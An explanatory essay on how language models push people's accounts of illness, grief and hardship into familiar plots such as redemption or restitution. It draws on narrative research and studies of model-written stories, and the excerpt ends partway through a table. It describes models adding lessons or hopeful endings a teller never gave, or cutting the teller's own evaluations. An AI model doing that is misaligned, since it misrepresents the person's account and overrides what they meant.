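# Story templates that language models impose on people's accounts of illness, loss and hardship

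## Common story shapes for hardship, and what a teller's framing is

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write and rewrite accounts of their own lives, including a cancer diagnosis, a disability, a parent's death or a few years of money trouble. Stories about such things often follow familiar plots. A person suffers and comes out wiser, or falls ill, gets treatment and gets well. A story template is a plot of this sort together with the ending that readers expect from it. Many different experiences fit the same template, though some fit only if details are left out. Models learned to write from human text that is full of these plots, so a model that helps with a story may also change it to fit one of them.

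The teller is the person whose life the story is about and who asks for help telling it. The source account is whatever the teller said or wrote before the model changed it. The teller's framing is what the teller takes the events to mean: what caused them, who (if anyone) was to blame, how much they hurt, and whether anything turned out well in the end. A model can keep every date and diagnosis and still lose the framing, so fidelity to framing needs its own name, separate from factual accuracy.

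### Events, and what the teller makes of them

The distinction between facts and framing closely matches one that Labov and Waletzky drew in *Narrative Analysis* (1967), which set out a method for studying the stories ordinary people tell aloud about their own experiences. Many of their recordings were answers to the question of whether the speaker had ever been in serious danger of being killed. They gave narrative two functions. The referential function is to report events, in clauses that follow the order in which the events happened. The evaluative function is to show the narrator's attitude, by making some of those events count for more than others. They thought a story that only reported events was abnormal, even "empty or pointless".

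*'Oral versions of personal experience'* (Johnstone, 2016), a review of this line of work, illustrates the two functions with an American woman's story about skidding off a snowy road with "Grandma" in the car. "I hit the brake" and "the car stopped" report events. "There was nothing I could do to control it" is evaluation. Without that sentence, the reader would still know that the car was damaged, but not that the driver thinks the skid was beyond her control. Johnstone shows that evaluation also takes less obvious forms, including extra detail, comparisons with what might have happened, and repetition ("I hit the brake, I hit the brake lightly"), which an editor tidying the prose would probably cut first.

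Most of a teller's framing lies in evaluation of this kind, though the choice of events matters too. Thirty years after the first paper, Labov described how a narrator builds a story backwards. The narrator picks the event most worth reporting, then traces its causes back to a situation that seems to need no explaining. Labov's example is Harold Shambaugh's twelve-line story of how a Norwegian sailor cut his throat in a bar in Buenos Aires. Shambaugh starts with himself at a table, drinking with his shipmates. The sailor comes over with "a bunch o' junk" about Shambaugh sitting with his woman, Shambaugh shoves him and tells him to go away, and the next thing he knows he is on the floor. Labov notes that there may well have been a woman at that table, and that the sailor would have begun the story earlier. When Labov asked further questions, Shambaugh added that one of his friends had hit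 the sailor with a chair and killed him. An assistant that started the story earlier, or added the death for completeness, would stay within the facts but change who appears to be the injured party.

Labov and Waletzky's scheme has limits for stories of illness. Johnstone reports the objection that it favours one genre, the story with a climax, and plays down the listener's part in shaping it. Other researchers have described "habitual" narratives, which have no single decisive event, and someone describing ten years of chronic pain may well be telling one. Feelings are another difficulty. Labov observed that university-educated, upper-middle-class speakers tend to report their emotions, while many working-class narrators mention them sparingly. He was surprised to find therapeutically minded writers treating bereaved people who leave their feelings out as impaired. Labov thought the plainest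 accounts move listeners most, though he conceded that no hard data supported this. An account of a death that leaves out feelings may therefore be complete, and a helper who adds them changes the account.

### Redemption and contamination

The psychologist Dan McAdams gave researchers two categories for turns of fortune in a life story. In a redemption sequence, something bad leads to something good, such as growth, closeness or a lesson. In a contamination sequence, later events spoil something good. *Potentially therapeutic effects of telling and retelling meaningful life stories* (Otenen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example of each from McAdams and his colleague Kate McLean. In the redemption example, a woman says her father's death renewed her ties with the rest of the family. In the contamination example, a man is delighted by a promotion, then learns that his friend lost a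 job because of it.

Sagi and Jones (2018), in *Cognition and Emotion in Narratives of Redemption*, list the six kinds of redemption that McAdams found common in American life stories: sin to forgiveness, slavery to freedom, poverty to wealth, sickness to health, ignorance to knowledge, and immaturity to fulfilment. In each, they argue, the tone becomes more positive and the teller begins to reason about the trouble in a way that explains how good came of it. A cheerful last line alone would change the tone without supplying that explanation.

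An account needs little to be labelled redemptive. In Sagi and Jones's material, 97 current and former schoolteachers described the worst time in their lives. Two coders looked for any sense of goodness or growth that came out of the trouble and found it in 46 accounts. One is about a student whose mother died a month into a master's degree, just before the financial crash. The student faced debt and a shrinking job market, drank in front of the television, lost hair, slept badly, and got through with the support of a partner and friends. The account ends with the writer "a lot more pessimistic and cynical since then, but also more appreciative". The coding would not distinguish this account from a version that presented the whole ordeal as a lesson in gratitude.

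### Restitution, chaos and quest

The best-known set of plots for illness stories comes from the sociologist Arthur Frank, who had been through heart disease and testicular cancer himself. In *The Wounded Storyteller* (1995), he distinguished restitution, chaos and quest stories. Meagan Brennan, a Sydney doctor who works in breast medicine, restated them for colleagues in the medical newsletter InSight+ (2026).

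In a restitution story, the person was healthy, fell ill, is having treatment and will be healthy again. Medicine is the hero, and the patient mostly receives treatment. Brennan says patients and doctors find this version most comfortable, but objects that it cannot accommodate an uncertain diagnosis, side effects or partial recovery. A quest story treats illness as a journey that changes the person, who finds some purpose in it and often wants to help others. Quest stories nearly always contain a redemption sequence in McAdams's sense, but restitution stories need not, since the person may return to the old life having learned nothing.

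Chaos stories have no such movement. Events come disconnected and out of order, the illness has affected work, money and family, and the teller cannot see an end to it. A contamination story, by contrast, has a clear order, from good to bad. Chaos is hard to tell because telling requires some sequence, and someone still in the middle of events lacks the distance needed to put them in order. It is also hard to listen to, because listeners cannot follow what happened, hear no hopeful ending and have nothing obvious to do. Brennan admits having felt frustrated by patients who could not give a timeline of their symptoms. Doctors naturally want to take control and organise the chaos, Brennan writes, but this "may not be the best response", and the patient may need them to acknowledge the distress and bear witness to it. When a teller asks a chatbot to make such an account clearer, the result is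 usually more orderly, even though the disorder may be the most truthful part of the account.

Brennan at first resisted the three types as pigeonholes, but came to accept them after listening to several hundred more patients. The types need not be exhaustive. Frank's sequel, *A Quieter Illness*, adds a fourth, the "stillness" narrative, in which the teller seeks no cure and claims no quest, yet feels no chaos. Someone with a condition that will neither kill them nor go away might recognise it.

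### Master narratives

A master narrative is a story template that a culture treats as the normal and valued way to describe a kind of experience. The overcoming story, in which a person defeats a difficulty through effort and character, is likely one for disability and hardship.

Shapiro (2011), in *Illness narratives*, calls such plots "meta-narratives" and explains how they influence patients. People build their stories from the plots available in their time and place. Family, friends and doctors then favour some stories over others, and patients who sound optimistic and cooperative confirm doctors' view of themselves as competent and kind. This disadvantages patients who are angry or despairing, or whose illness offers no resolution, including many people with chronic conditions. Shared plots are also useful. Frank (2022), in *Why Wounded Storytellers Need to be Vulnerable Readers*, argues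 that they make it possible to tell and recognise a particular story, although experience always exceeds what a story can tell.

In *Coding Manual*, Seaman, Hartman and Coppens criticise their field for a "protagonist bias", the assumption that first-person accounts are the best place to look for master narratives. People also pass on and contest these narratives in the conversations around a person's life, which now include conversations with chatbots.

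### Four kinds of help

The evidence that people bring such material to chatbots is anecdotal. Ellen O'Connell Whittet teaches writing at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and The College Fix's *Students increasingly outsource writing their personal memoirs to ChatGPT* quotes at length from her essay on the subject in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Some students have told her that they use AI to organize personal memories. They "feed in their traumas, their family histories, their griefs, and their joys", and get back "a neatly packaged narrative, complete with metaphor, pacing, and insight". This is one teacher's impression, with no count of how many students do it.

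One published case is Kate Gilgan's essay about losing custody of her child, which ran in the New York Times column Modern Love in November 2025. According to Defector's *Why Would You Ask AI To Tell The Story Of Your Own Life?*, Gilgan told the website Futurism that AI did not generate the essay's content. She used several chatbots while planning and editing it, partly to find patterns in earlier columns and fit the piece to the series editor's taste, and she compared their role to that of a human editor who rephrases a sentence or two. Neither case shows that a model changed what a story meant, but they show that people can give models very different jobs, and the job largely determines where framing is at risk.

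Suppose the teacher who lost a parent during the master's degree had given a chatbot only the facts (mother died, markets crashed, graduated in debt) and asked for an essay. Without follow-up questions, the model would have to add nearly all the evaluation itself, from how the grief felt to what came of it. Expanding an account can also lose part of its meaning. One of Labov and Waletzky's speakers, asked about a time of mortal danger, said "I don't really like to talk about it" and then, when pressed, said in four short clauses that someone had drunk too much and attacked the speaker, and that a friend came in and stopped it. A listener can learn something about the event from how brief the answer is, and that would be lost in an essay of eight hundred words.

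If the teacher instead brought the full draft and asked for a rewrite, the model would have the framing in front of it but might soften or cut it. "Pessimistic and cynical" might become "more guarded", or disappear and leave only the appreciation. Changing the order can also distort the account. To illustrate a point of grammar, Labov and Waletzky recast the four clauses about the attack so that the friend "came in just in time to stop" the drunk person "from attacking me". The speaker had described an attack that happened, but in their version the friend may have prevented it. Two careful linguists made this change with the transcript in front of them, apparently without noticing, which suggests how easily a rewrite can alter what happened.

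A summary leaves things out, so the model must decide what the point was. "A student loses a parent and learns to value friends" and "a student loses a parent and comes out more cynical" are both defensible one-line summaries of the teacher's account. An interpretation also explains the events by naming a cause or a lesson. It may do so in words the teller never used, such as "I now realize", that look back from a later understanding.

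Finally, the model may interview the teller. Its questions partly determine what the teller talks about, even though the teller supplies every word of the answers. McAdams, in *The Life Story Interview*, tells participants that the story is selective and that the interviewer will ask about a few key scenes. Labov and Waletzky noticed a stronger effect in their recordings. A speaker who had said yes to the question about mortal danger then had to show that the danger was real, and shaped the story accordingly. A chatbot that asks "What did this teach you?" puts the teller under a similar obligation to produce a lesson. The change then happens before any source account exists, so comparing the transcript with the finished text will not reveal it.

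### When a redemptive ending is an imposition

Tellers often mean the redemptive endings they give their stories, and some research links redemptive telling with better outcomes. Such endings are also common when nobody has prompted the teller to describe growth. Otenen and colleagues asked American adults for a memory they found meaningful, then scored the wording with sentiment software. The memories grew more positive towards the end, more so than comparison stories that other people had been asked to write as happy or sad. But in about four in ten of the 106 memories long enough to divide into parts, the last part was more negative than the middle.

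Shapiro also warns against the opposite prejudice, common among scholars, that a raw, defiant story must be more authentic than a conventional one. A woman with ovarian cancer may want to leave her children a story of wisdom and love. That story leaves out much of what she went through, and she may know this when she chooses it.

A model therefore imposes a meaning when it supplies one the teller did not give. If the woman with cancer writes that the illness brought her closer to her children, a model that keeps the sentence imposes nothing, and neither does one that writes a hopeful ending because she asked for it. If she wrote only that her children visited on Sundays, and the model writes that the illness drew the family together, it has imposed a redemption sequence, even if the result reads kindly. A model can also impose a meaning by cutting. If it removes the cynicism from the teacher's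 last sentence, it leaves a gain without a cost, which the teacher never claimed. A model that removes a teller's religious consolation because it sounds trite, or adds bitterness for realism, is imposing too.

Applying the test requires the source account, or at least a record of what the teller asked for. Without either, a reader cannot tell whether the uplifting close of a finished essay was the teller's. The test also cannot be applied to stories that models invent about imaginary people. Researchers can use these stories to learn which endings the models favour, but there is no teller whose meaning the models could have replaced.

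## What redemptive storytelling does for tellers and listeners

People who tell their life stories redemptively tend to be doing better than those who do not, and experiments suggest that writing such a story can slightly raise a person's sense of meaning. These findings give some support to the idea that a model helps tellers by adding a redemptive ending. But American listeners also prefer people who tell redemptive stories, and some mental health services treat a happy ending as proof of recovery, so people may supply one for reasons that have little to do with what happened. None of this research involved language models.

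### Redemptive life stories and well-being

*Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, an intellectual autobiography, describes how McAdams came to study the redemptive life stories told by highly generative Americans, people strongly committed to the welfare of later generations. In 2015, McAdams and Guo tested the link between generativity and redemptive stories. Interviewers spent two to three hours with each of 157 people in their mid-fifties from the Chicago area, asking them to treat their lives as a book with chapters, characters and themes. Coders then looked for five themes: early advantage, sensitivity to suffering, moral steadfastness, prosocial goals and redemption sequences. According to PsyPost (2015), a psychology news site, all five were associated with higher self-reported generativity, and people with better mental health told more strongly redemptive stories. Black participants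 also told more strongly redemptive stories than white participants, which surprised the researchers.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Redemptive telling may help people flourish, but people whose troubles ended well also have more good endings to report, and someone in low spirits may remember the same events more darkly. Studies that follow people over time are somewhat better evidence. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* (Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw, 2025) cites one in which newly recovering alcoholics who described their last drink as the start of a positive change were more likely to be sober several months later. The stories came before the outcome, but people with better prospects of staying sober may have told more hopeful stories. Among adult children of alcoholics, however, McCoy and Dunlop (2017) found that those more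 inclined to tell redemptive stories had worse emotional functioning.

### Rewriting a life as a hero's journey

Experiments can separate the effect of a story from the effect of the life it describes. *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments and three correlational studies. The hero's journey is a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell traced through myths from many cultures. The researchers reduced Campbell's seventeen steps to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. The plot is redemptive, but it also includes allies and a quest.

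In the first correlational study, 592 Americans rated how far their lives contained these elements and how meaningful their lives felt. The two ratings were strongly related, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). Rogers and colleagues showed statistically that the scales measure separable things, but some of the correlation probably comes from similar wording. One scale includes "My life has a clear objective", and the other asks about life goals that keep a person going.

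The next two studies reduced this problem by having coders judge life stories that people told aloud. In 414 recordings of about three minutes each, people whose stories were closer to a hero's journey found more meaning in life and reported slightly less depression. The other study used 60 of the long interviews from the McAdams and Guo project. Redemption sequences predicted flourishing in these interviews, but the association shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the hero's journey as a whole. Some of what earlier research credited to redemption may therefore reflect other parts of the story, such as having allies or a goal. This is tentative because the sample was small and the coders' agreement was modest.

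The researchers wrote eight prompts that followed the order of the plot. Participants wrote a sentence or two on each of the seven elements, including what had stood in their way, who had helped and how they had grown, and then described how they might see themselves as "a hero on an epic journey". A comparison group answered eight prompts about neutral parts of their lives, such as noticeable items in their homes. The table shows the main results of four experiments. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

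| People | What the researchers measured | Hero's journey | Neutral task | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Likeness of the person's life story to a hero's journey, rated by coders | 3.18 | 2.98 | 0.29 |
| 381 | Meaning in life, self-rated | 5.14 | 4.83 | 0.22 |
| 381 | Flourishing, self-rated | 5.43 | 5.15 | 0.26 |
| 275 | Accuracy at spotting a hidden pattern in strings of letters | 3.58 | 3.46 | 0.04 |
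| 267 | Seeing a personal problem more positively, self-rated | 5.12 | 4.82 | 0.26 |
| 267 | Resilient coping with that problem, self-rated | 5.60 | 5.22 | 0.41 |
| 267 | Resilience of the person's written plans, rated by coders | 3.46 | 3.40 | not significant |

The exercise improved how people saw their lives and problems, mostly by small amounts, but had less effect on what they could do. In the letter task, the hero's-journey group picked out about 11 per cent more strings as fitting the pattern, whether or not they did, and was no more accurate. The group also reported coping better with a personal problem, yet coders rated its plans for the coming month about the same as the other group's. Rogers and colleagues argue that events in real life seldom have a "true" meaning to detect. That is fair for what a bankruptcy taught someone, but less fair for what caused it or who was to blame,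 and retelling the story can change people's answers to those questions too.

The remaining experiment divided 449 people into four groups to test which part of the exercise mattered. Those who did the full exercise rated the meaning in their lives at 5.73 on average, against 5.20 for the neutral task. A third group answered the same questions about challenges, allies and so on in random order, with no mention of heroes, and averaged 5.46. A fourth described eight episodes of themselves as an "epic hero" and averaged 5.49. Ratings were clearly higher after the full exercise than after the neutral task, but not significantly higher than after the two partial versions. Thinking about one's friends and goals may provide much of the benefit without the plot. No group wrote a tragedy, or a story about accepting something that would not improve, so the experiments cannot show that a redemptive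 shape works better than other coherent shapes.

The participants were all American and came from general online samples. When people named their most important problem, it most often concerned work. The researchers do not know how long the effects last, and it is unclear whether the exercise would help someone with a new diagnosis or a recent bereavement.

Telling a story may itself bring some relief. When Otenen and colleagues had people retell a meaningful memory after three or four days, both the pleasant and the painful emotions attached to it had weakened. They see this as potentially therapeutic, but the study had no comparison group that waited as long without retelling, so the change may be due to the passage of time.

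### What listeners reward

A redemptive ending also changes how other people see the teller. McLean, Delker and colleagues (2020), in *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S*, had 1,872 American adults rate accounts of six traumatic events. The raters reliably preferred accounts that ended in redemption to those that ended badly. They also credited the redemptive tellers with more of the traits Americans value, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability.

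Delker, Salton and colleagues (2020), in *Who has to tell their trauma story*, asked whether survivors of sexual violence get the same benefit. The two papers share a table describing the participants, so they draw on the same people and do not confirm each other independently. Each participant read six first-person stories of about 120 words, two about sexual violence and the others about a car accident, a hurricane, a life-threatening childhood illness and the sudden death of a friend. In one version of each story the teller was still suffering at the end, in another the teller had grown, and in a third the teller had also begun helping other victims.

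In one part of the study, each reader saw only one kind of ending. For stories of accidents, hurricanes, illness and bereavement, a redemptive ending lowered ratings of how difficult the story was to tell from 3.78 to 3.23 on a five-point scale. For stories of sexual violence, it made little difference (4.43 against 4.26). Readers also liked narrators of sexual violence slightly less than other narrators, whatever the ending.

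Readers felt a little more strongly that people who had recovered from the other traumas ought to speak up for the sake of others, with the rating rising from 2.26 to 2.46. They did not feel this about survivors of sexual violence who had recovered, although the researchers had expected them to. A redemptive ending may therefore make an illness or a bereavement seem easier to talk about, but also slightly more of a duty to talk about.

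The averages also show a pattern that Delker and colleagues did not test. Narrators of sexual violence scored 2.82 for likeability when they were still suffering and 3.33 when they had grown. That gap is several times larger than the one between types of trauma. If the gap is real, survivors who have not recovered lose considerably more goodwill because of how their story ends than because of what happened to them.

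The stories were short and invented, and about seven in ten of the readers were university students, so the size of the effects outside the study is uncertain. Their direction is plausible, though, and gives tellers a practical reason to want a hopeful ending. A model that adds such an ending unasked may win the teller some goodwill, but that goodwill would be based on a recovery the teller never reported.

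### Recovery stories in mental health services

Peer support workers in mental health care have lived through mental distress themselves and help others partly by telling their own stories of recovery. Many studies find that listeners gain hope, reassurance and new ways of understanding their suffering. *How to Tell a Recovery Story ‘Professionally’* (Faccio, Rocelli and colleagues, 2026) describes both this benefit and the criticism of such stories. Woods, one of the critics, calls the recovery narrative a genre that requires tellers to show insight into their own distress and to inspire others. Voronka and Grant describe the acceptable version as "progress from tragedy to triumph". Costa writes about the pressure on service users to share stories that suit the professionals who ask for them.

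Critics worry mainly about what recovery stories leave out. A plot about one person's progress makes hardship look like an individual matter, even where poverty or mistreatment caused much of it. Services have little use for angry stories, or for accounts of abuse and political protest, so these go unheard. The remaining stories reflect well on the services, which can then use them for institutional purposes. The critics object to requiring people to tell a recovery story in order to be heard, not to sincere recovery stories themselves.

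To study how people learn the genre, Faccio and colleagues interviewed 16 people finishing Italy's first national training for peer support workers, a course of twelve residential modules and two placements. At the end, each trainee read a recovery story to the group, which sat in a circle, listened without comment and thanked the reader. The trainees had come to believe that a story needed a method as well as experience. They talked about controlling emotion, choosing what to share and adapting the story to the audience. Some thought that being able to tell the story was itself a demonstration of recovery, which puts people who cannot tell it in a difficult position. But the trainees defended stories without happy endings and thought that a positive story does not always help the listener.

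The researchers did not compare trainees' stories from before and after the course, so the interviews show what trainees believed about good stories, not how their own accounts changed. The course admitted only people with stable mental health, and the researchers did not interview the three trainees who did not finish it, so the study may well have missed people whom the format suited badly. The researchers conclude that training should teach people to direct their own stories without standardising them.

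### How American is the template?

McAdams ties redemption to American history and its ideals of freedom and self-improvement. The researchers behind the 2015 interviews said that only further work could show whether their finding held in other cultures, according to *Societally-Engaged Adults See Their Lives as Redemption Stories*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science.

In a small comparison, Mansfield and colleagues asked 107 students at an American university and 25 at a British one to write about a turning point in their lives. Most chose some kind of adversity. Coders judged 66.4 per cent of the American stories and 60 per cent of the British ones redemptive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 25 people in the British group, the study could also easily have missed a real difference, and about a quarter of that group were citizens of other countries.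 Mansfield and colleagues also asked for "an important change" and for what the event showed about the writer, which encourages people to draw a lesson. The result still shows that redemptive telling is common among students outside the United States.

In both the American and British groups, people who wrote more redemptive stories tended to have a larger rise in well-being and positive emotion straight after writing, though only the American correlations were statistically significant. One American student, diagnosed with type 1 diabetes at 16, listed maturity, patience and independence among the results of the illness and ended up grateful for the diagnosis. Another participant described rushing to a friend's house after the friend's boyfriend had hit her with his car, and learning that she had died at 17. That story ends with a "gaping hole" that nobody can do anything about. Unresolved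 endings like this were more common in the British group.

Other research suggests that story templates differ from place to place. Mansfield and colleagues cite a British study in which people who imagined living through a national tragedy were as likely to write about recuperation (carrying on with lasting scars) as about redemption. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Study explores how culture shapes the stories we tell about adversity*, reports on work by Ariana Turner and colleagues with adults in Japan, Denmark, Israel and the United States. The themes of people's stories differed across cultures, as did the links between those themes and well-being. Some people accepted a difficulty without claiming that it had transformed them.

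Britons do tell redemptive stories about terrible events. Partington, Walsh and Labhardt (2025), in *Experiencing Traumatic Violence*, found redemption sequences in an interview with a 55-year-old man who had survived a prolonged knife attack in his own home, though one case can't show how common this is. Earlier research in the United States, which Mansfield and colleagues summarise, found that people told fewer than half of their important memories as redemptive stories, even when the memories were difficult. A model that turned nearly every account of hardship into a redemptive story would therefore differ from American tellers too.

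### People who do not live by stories

Nearly all these researchers assume that people make sense of their lives as stories. The philosopher Galen Strawson attacked this assumption in *Against Narrativity* (2004), which Otenen and colleagues cite for the view that narrative identity is too undefined to be useful. Strawson goes further, rejecting both the claim that people experience their lives as narratives and the claim that they ought to because a good life requires it. Some people, whom he calls Episodic, have little sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. Strawson counts himself among them and thinks such lives can go perfectly well. He also argues that retelling the past tends to alter the memory of it, so people who do this habitually may come to understand themselves less accurately.

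Marya Schechtman, a philosopher who defends the narrative view, replies that it demands much less than Strawson supposes. A person needs only to understand the present as following from the past and leading to a future, and to be able to explain particular actions in those terms. They don't have to compose a life story or find a plot in it. Even an Episodic person has to live with earlier decisions. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't support any particular plot, because a life can have causes and consequences without being a journey towards growth.

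The psychological studies cannot settle the dispute, partly because of whom they include. Mansfield and colleagues excluded the quarter of their respondents who did not supply a usable narrative. Some of these people were probably in a hurry, but others may have had nothing they could tell as a story, and would have no turning point to report if a chatbot asked for one in their illness.

### Who chooses the shape, when, and for whom

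The benefits in the hero's-journey experiments and the harms that critics of recovery stories describe arose in very different situations. Rogers and colleagues assigned the plot, but participants chose which events to include and wrote every sentence themselves. In the cases that Costa and others describe, professionals decide which stories are acceptable, and people who refuse to tell one may not be listened to. No study cited here compares people who chose a redemptive story with people who had one imposed on them, so the importance of choice is an inference, though a reasonable one. When a language model writes the paragraph about growth, the situation matches neither of these, and the teller doesn't have to do the reflection that, according to Rogers and colleagues, produces the benefit.

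Timing probably matters as well. The student with diabetes was writing almost four years after the diagnosis and could report what had come of it. In the first month, the student could only have predicted that ending. Even later, a story can end well without growth. Mansfield and colleagues discuss a model by Perlin and Fivush that separates gaining a new strength from regaining what the person could do before. Someone who is back at work after a depression may want to say just that, without adding that the depression made them wiser.

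The audience also affects how people tell their stories. Strangers reward redemption, and the Italian trainees learned to adjust their stories to their listeners. The title of a conference poster, *Sharing Our Stories* (Wasinger, Costabile and Boytos, 2022), states that closeness to the listener reduces redemptive telling, although the abstract gives no figures. If that holds up, people tell more hopeful versions to those they know less well. The same teller could then want a redemptive ending for a scholarship application but not for a letter to a sister. A model given only the events and a request to "write my story" cannot tell which audience it is writing for unless the teller explains or the model asks.

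## The plots models choose when left free, and where the preference comes from

When someone asks a model for a story without specifying the plot or ending, the model chooses both. Researchers have studied these choices mostly in fiction, where models tend to write a single tidy plot in which the main character resolves the trouble and the narrator explains what it meant. These studies don't show what happens to a real person's account. They are most relevant when someone supplies a few facts and leaves the rest to the model.

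### Falling endings in film plots

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early count of story endings in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected 819 Wikipedia summaries of recent English-language films, leaving out famous films that a model might have memorised. They then gave GPT-4 each film's genre, title and opening situation, with the names changed, and had it write its own summary. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the summaries into seven story arcs by how the main character's fortunes rose and fell.

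Gradual falls ("riches to rags") made up 14.6 per cent of the human plots and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's. Plots with a fall, a recovery and a second fall ("Oedipus") made up 9.3 per cent of the human plots and 1.7 per cent of GPT-4's. Steady rises were more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0 per cent compared with 4.4 per cent. More than half of GPT-4's plots were "man in a hole" stories, in which someone who starts out well gets into trouble and finds a way out. This was also the most common arc in the human films, so GPT-4 exaggerated screenwriters' existing preference for it.

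The man-in-a-hole arc has the same outline as Frank's restitution story. An account of a progressive illness would follow the riches-to-rags arc, which GPT-4 used in about one in eighty of its plots. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The preference also depended on the prompt. When Tian and colleagues had a model reason about story arcs before writing, its plots were about 45 per cent more diverse than when they simply asked for a story.

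### Stated morals and endings decided by choice

The most detailed evidence on later models comes from Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies and had a model write a prompt that could have produced each one. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the human originals, the collection has 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

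There were too many stories for people to read closely, so models also did the reading. GPT-5.1 reduced each of 600 sampled stories to a structured outline of characters, events, time, setting and other elements. It then compared the outlines of stories written to the same prompt and proposed multiple-choice questions that would tell the human and model versions apart. Merging near-duplicates left 304 questions, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. People checked 240 of the more than 18 million answers, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), though the sample was small.

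| Feature of the story | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution lies in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story conveys emotion through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |

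GPT-5.1 proposed the questions specifically to find differences, so these gaps are larger than a random list of story features would show. They are still consistent enough that a classifier using only the questions about plot and narration, not style, separated human from model stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. When the researchers had Gemini edit the clichés, padding and purple prose out of 278 of its own stories, the score for those stories fell by less than two points. Removing the stock phrases from a model's draft may therefore leave its plot almost unchanged.

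A narrator who explains the theme is doing what Labov and Waletzky called evaluation. This may merely be heavy-handed in a short story, but in a life story it means stating what an illness or a death meant, which is for the teller to decide.

An ending decided by the protagonist's choice resembles an overcoming story, where the outcome also has to depend on what the hero does. Outcomes in illness often depend on other things, such as whether a tumour responds to a drug or an insurer pays for it. If a model writes an ending to such an account that depends on the patient's resolve, it implies that patients who stay ill lacked resolve. The resemblance is only partial, because the question records who decides the outcome, not whether that person wins. A character who decides to stop treatment would also count. Nearly half of the human stories also had this kind of ending.

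The models' stories tended to be resolved and explained, but not necessarily cheerful. A character can reach understanding or acceptance without their circumstances improving. Human writers more often left open whether the character came to terms with what had happened. The five models also differed from one another. Claude's stories escalated least and tended to end quietly. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, and GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous.

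### Endings that arrive early

If a story is heading for a resolution throughout, a reader should be able to guess the ending well before the last page. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable endings are. Starting a tenth of the way into each story, a language model wrote 100 possible endings after every sentence, and a second model counted how many failed to match the real one. When the first model had seen at least 80 per cent of the text, 61 per cent of its guesses still failed for stories from The New Yorker, compared with 22 per cent for stories by ten leading models.

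Five expert readers rated six stories for tension. Their ratings broadly agreed with the measure, but six stories provide only weak evidence. A language model may also find other models' plots easier to guess than a human reader would, which would widen the gap.

An automated judge ranked the two groups in the opposite order. In EQ-Bench, a widely used creative writing test, Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, none of which directly measures tension. GPT-5.2's stories scored 83.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's scored 82.9, while the New Yorker stories scored 78.6. Sui and colleagues argue that the judge gives higher scores for qualities models already have, such as fluent prose and a complete structure.

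Many true accounts, like novels, have tension because the outcome is uncertain. Someone halfway through chemotherapy does not know how it will end. A version of their account in which every paragraph suggests recovery changes its meaning, even if it gets each appointment right.

### Restored, but not changed

The default plot is less clearly redemptive than it first appears. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. Each prompt asked for a "potential" story of a given nationality, such as American or Norwegian, and gave no plot. In most of the American stories, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in a big city. She learns that the town is losing its people or its history, organises a community event that revives it, and decides to stay. Norwegian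 stories add forest spirits to much the same plot. In one Ghanaian story, the hero revives a village by holding a festival and teaching the traditional dances.

These stories end well, but their characters rarely grow. The hero restores what the community lost, so the plot fits restitution better than redemption. An equivalent illness story would end with the patient back at work and the family back at the dinner table, with no claim that the illness taught them anything. That ending would suit someone who has recovered and sees no lesson in the illness, but not someone who cannot return to their old life. Rettberg and Wigers also found that the stories sanitised real conflicts, which would be a more serious fault in an account of poverty or abuse.

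Naming a nationality probably encouraged plots about heritage, and gpt-4o-mini is a small, old model. Its stories still show that a model can favor good endings without favoring plots about growth.

Other evidence bears more directly on growth. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families a list of 200 instructions for a story and had them choose which to follow. In the main version of the task, the models picked changes of direction marked as positive about twice as often as their share of the list would predict. Among instructions about events, they also favoured those in which someone's knowledge or understanding changes. Choosing from a list requires no writing skill, so the result is some evidence that ease of writing isn't the only reason models write hopeful turns. But the models chose instructions about style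 78 per cent more often than instructions about events.

Models' tendency to write hopeful stories has also interfered with other research. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) examined how models portray demographic groups. Stories written to a basic prompt were so consistently positive that they could hide other associations. The researchers added a set of prompts that called for difficulty and disappointment and discouraged positive resolutions.

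### Models before and after tuning

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, using a vast collection of writing. Developers then tune it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They follow this with preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers that human or automated judges rate more highly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo models from each of these steps, so researchers can give every version the same task and see what changed.

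*Narrative Flattening* (2026) did this with a large OLMo model. Li, Zhu and colleagues cut off human stories at various points, had each version of the model continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion in every sentence. The table gives approximate shares of sentences by emotion for continuations of New Yorker stories.

| Emotion | Human writers | Base model | Fully tuned model |
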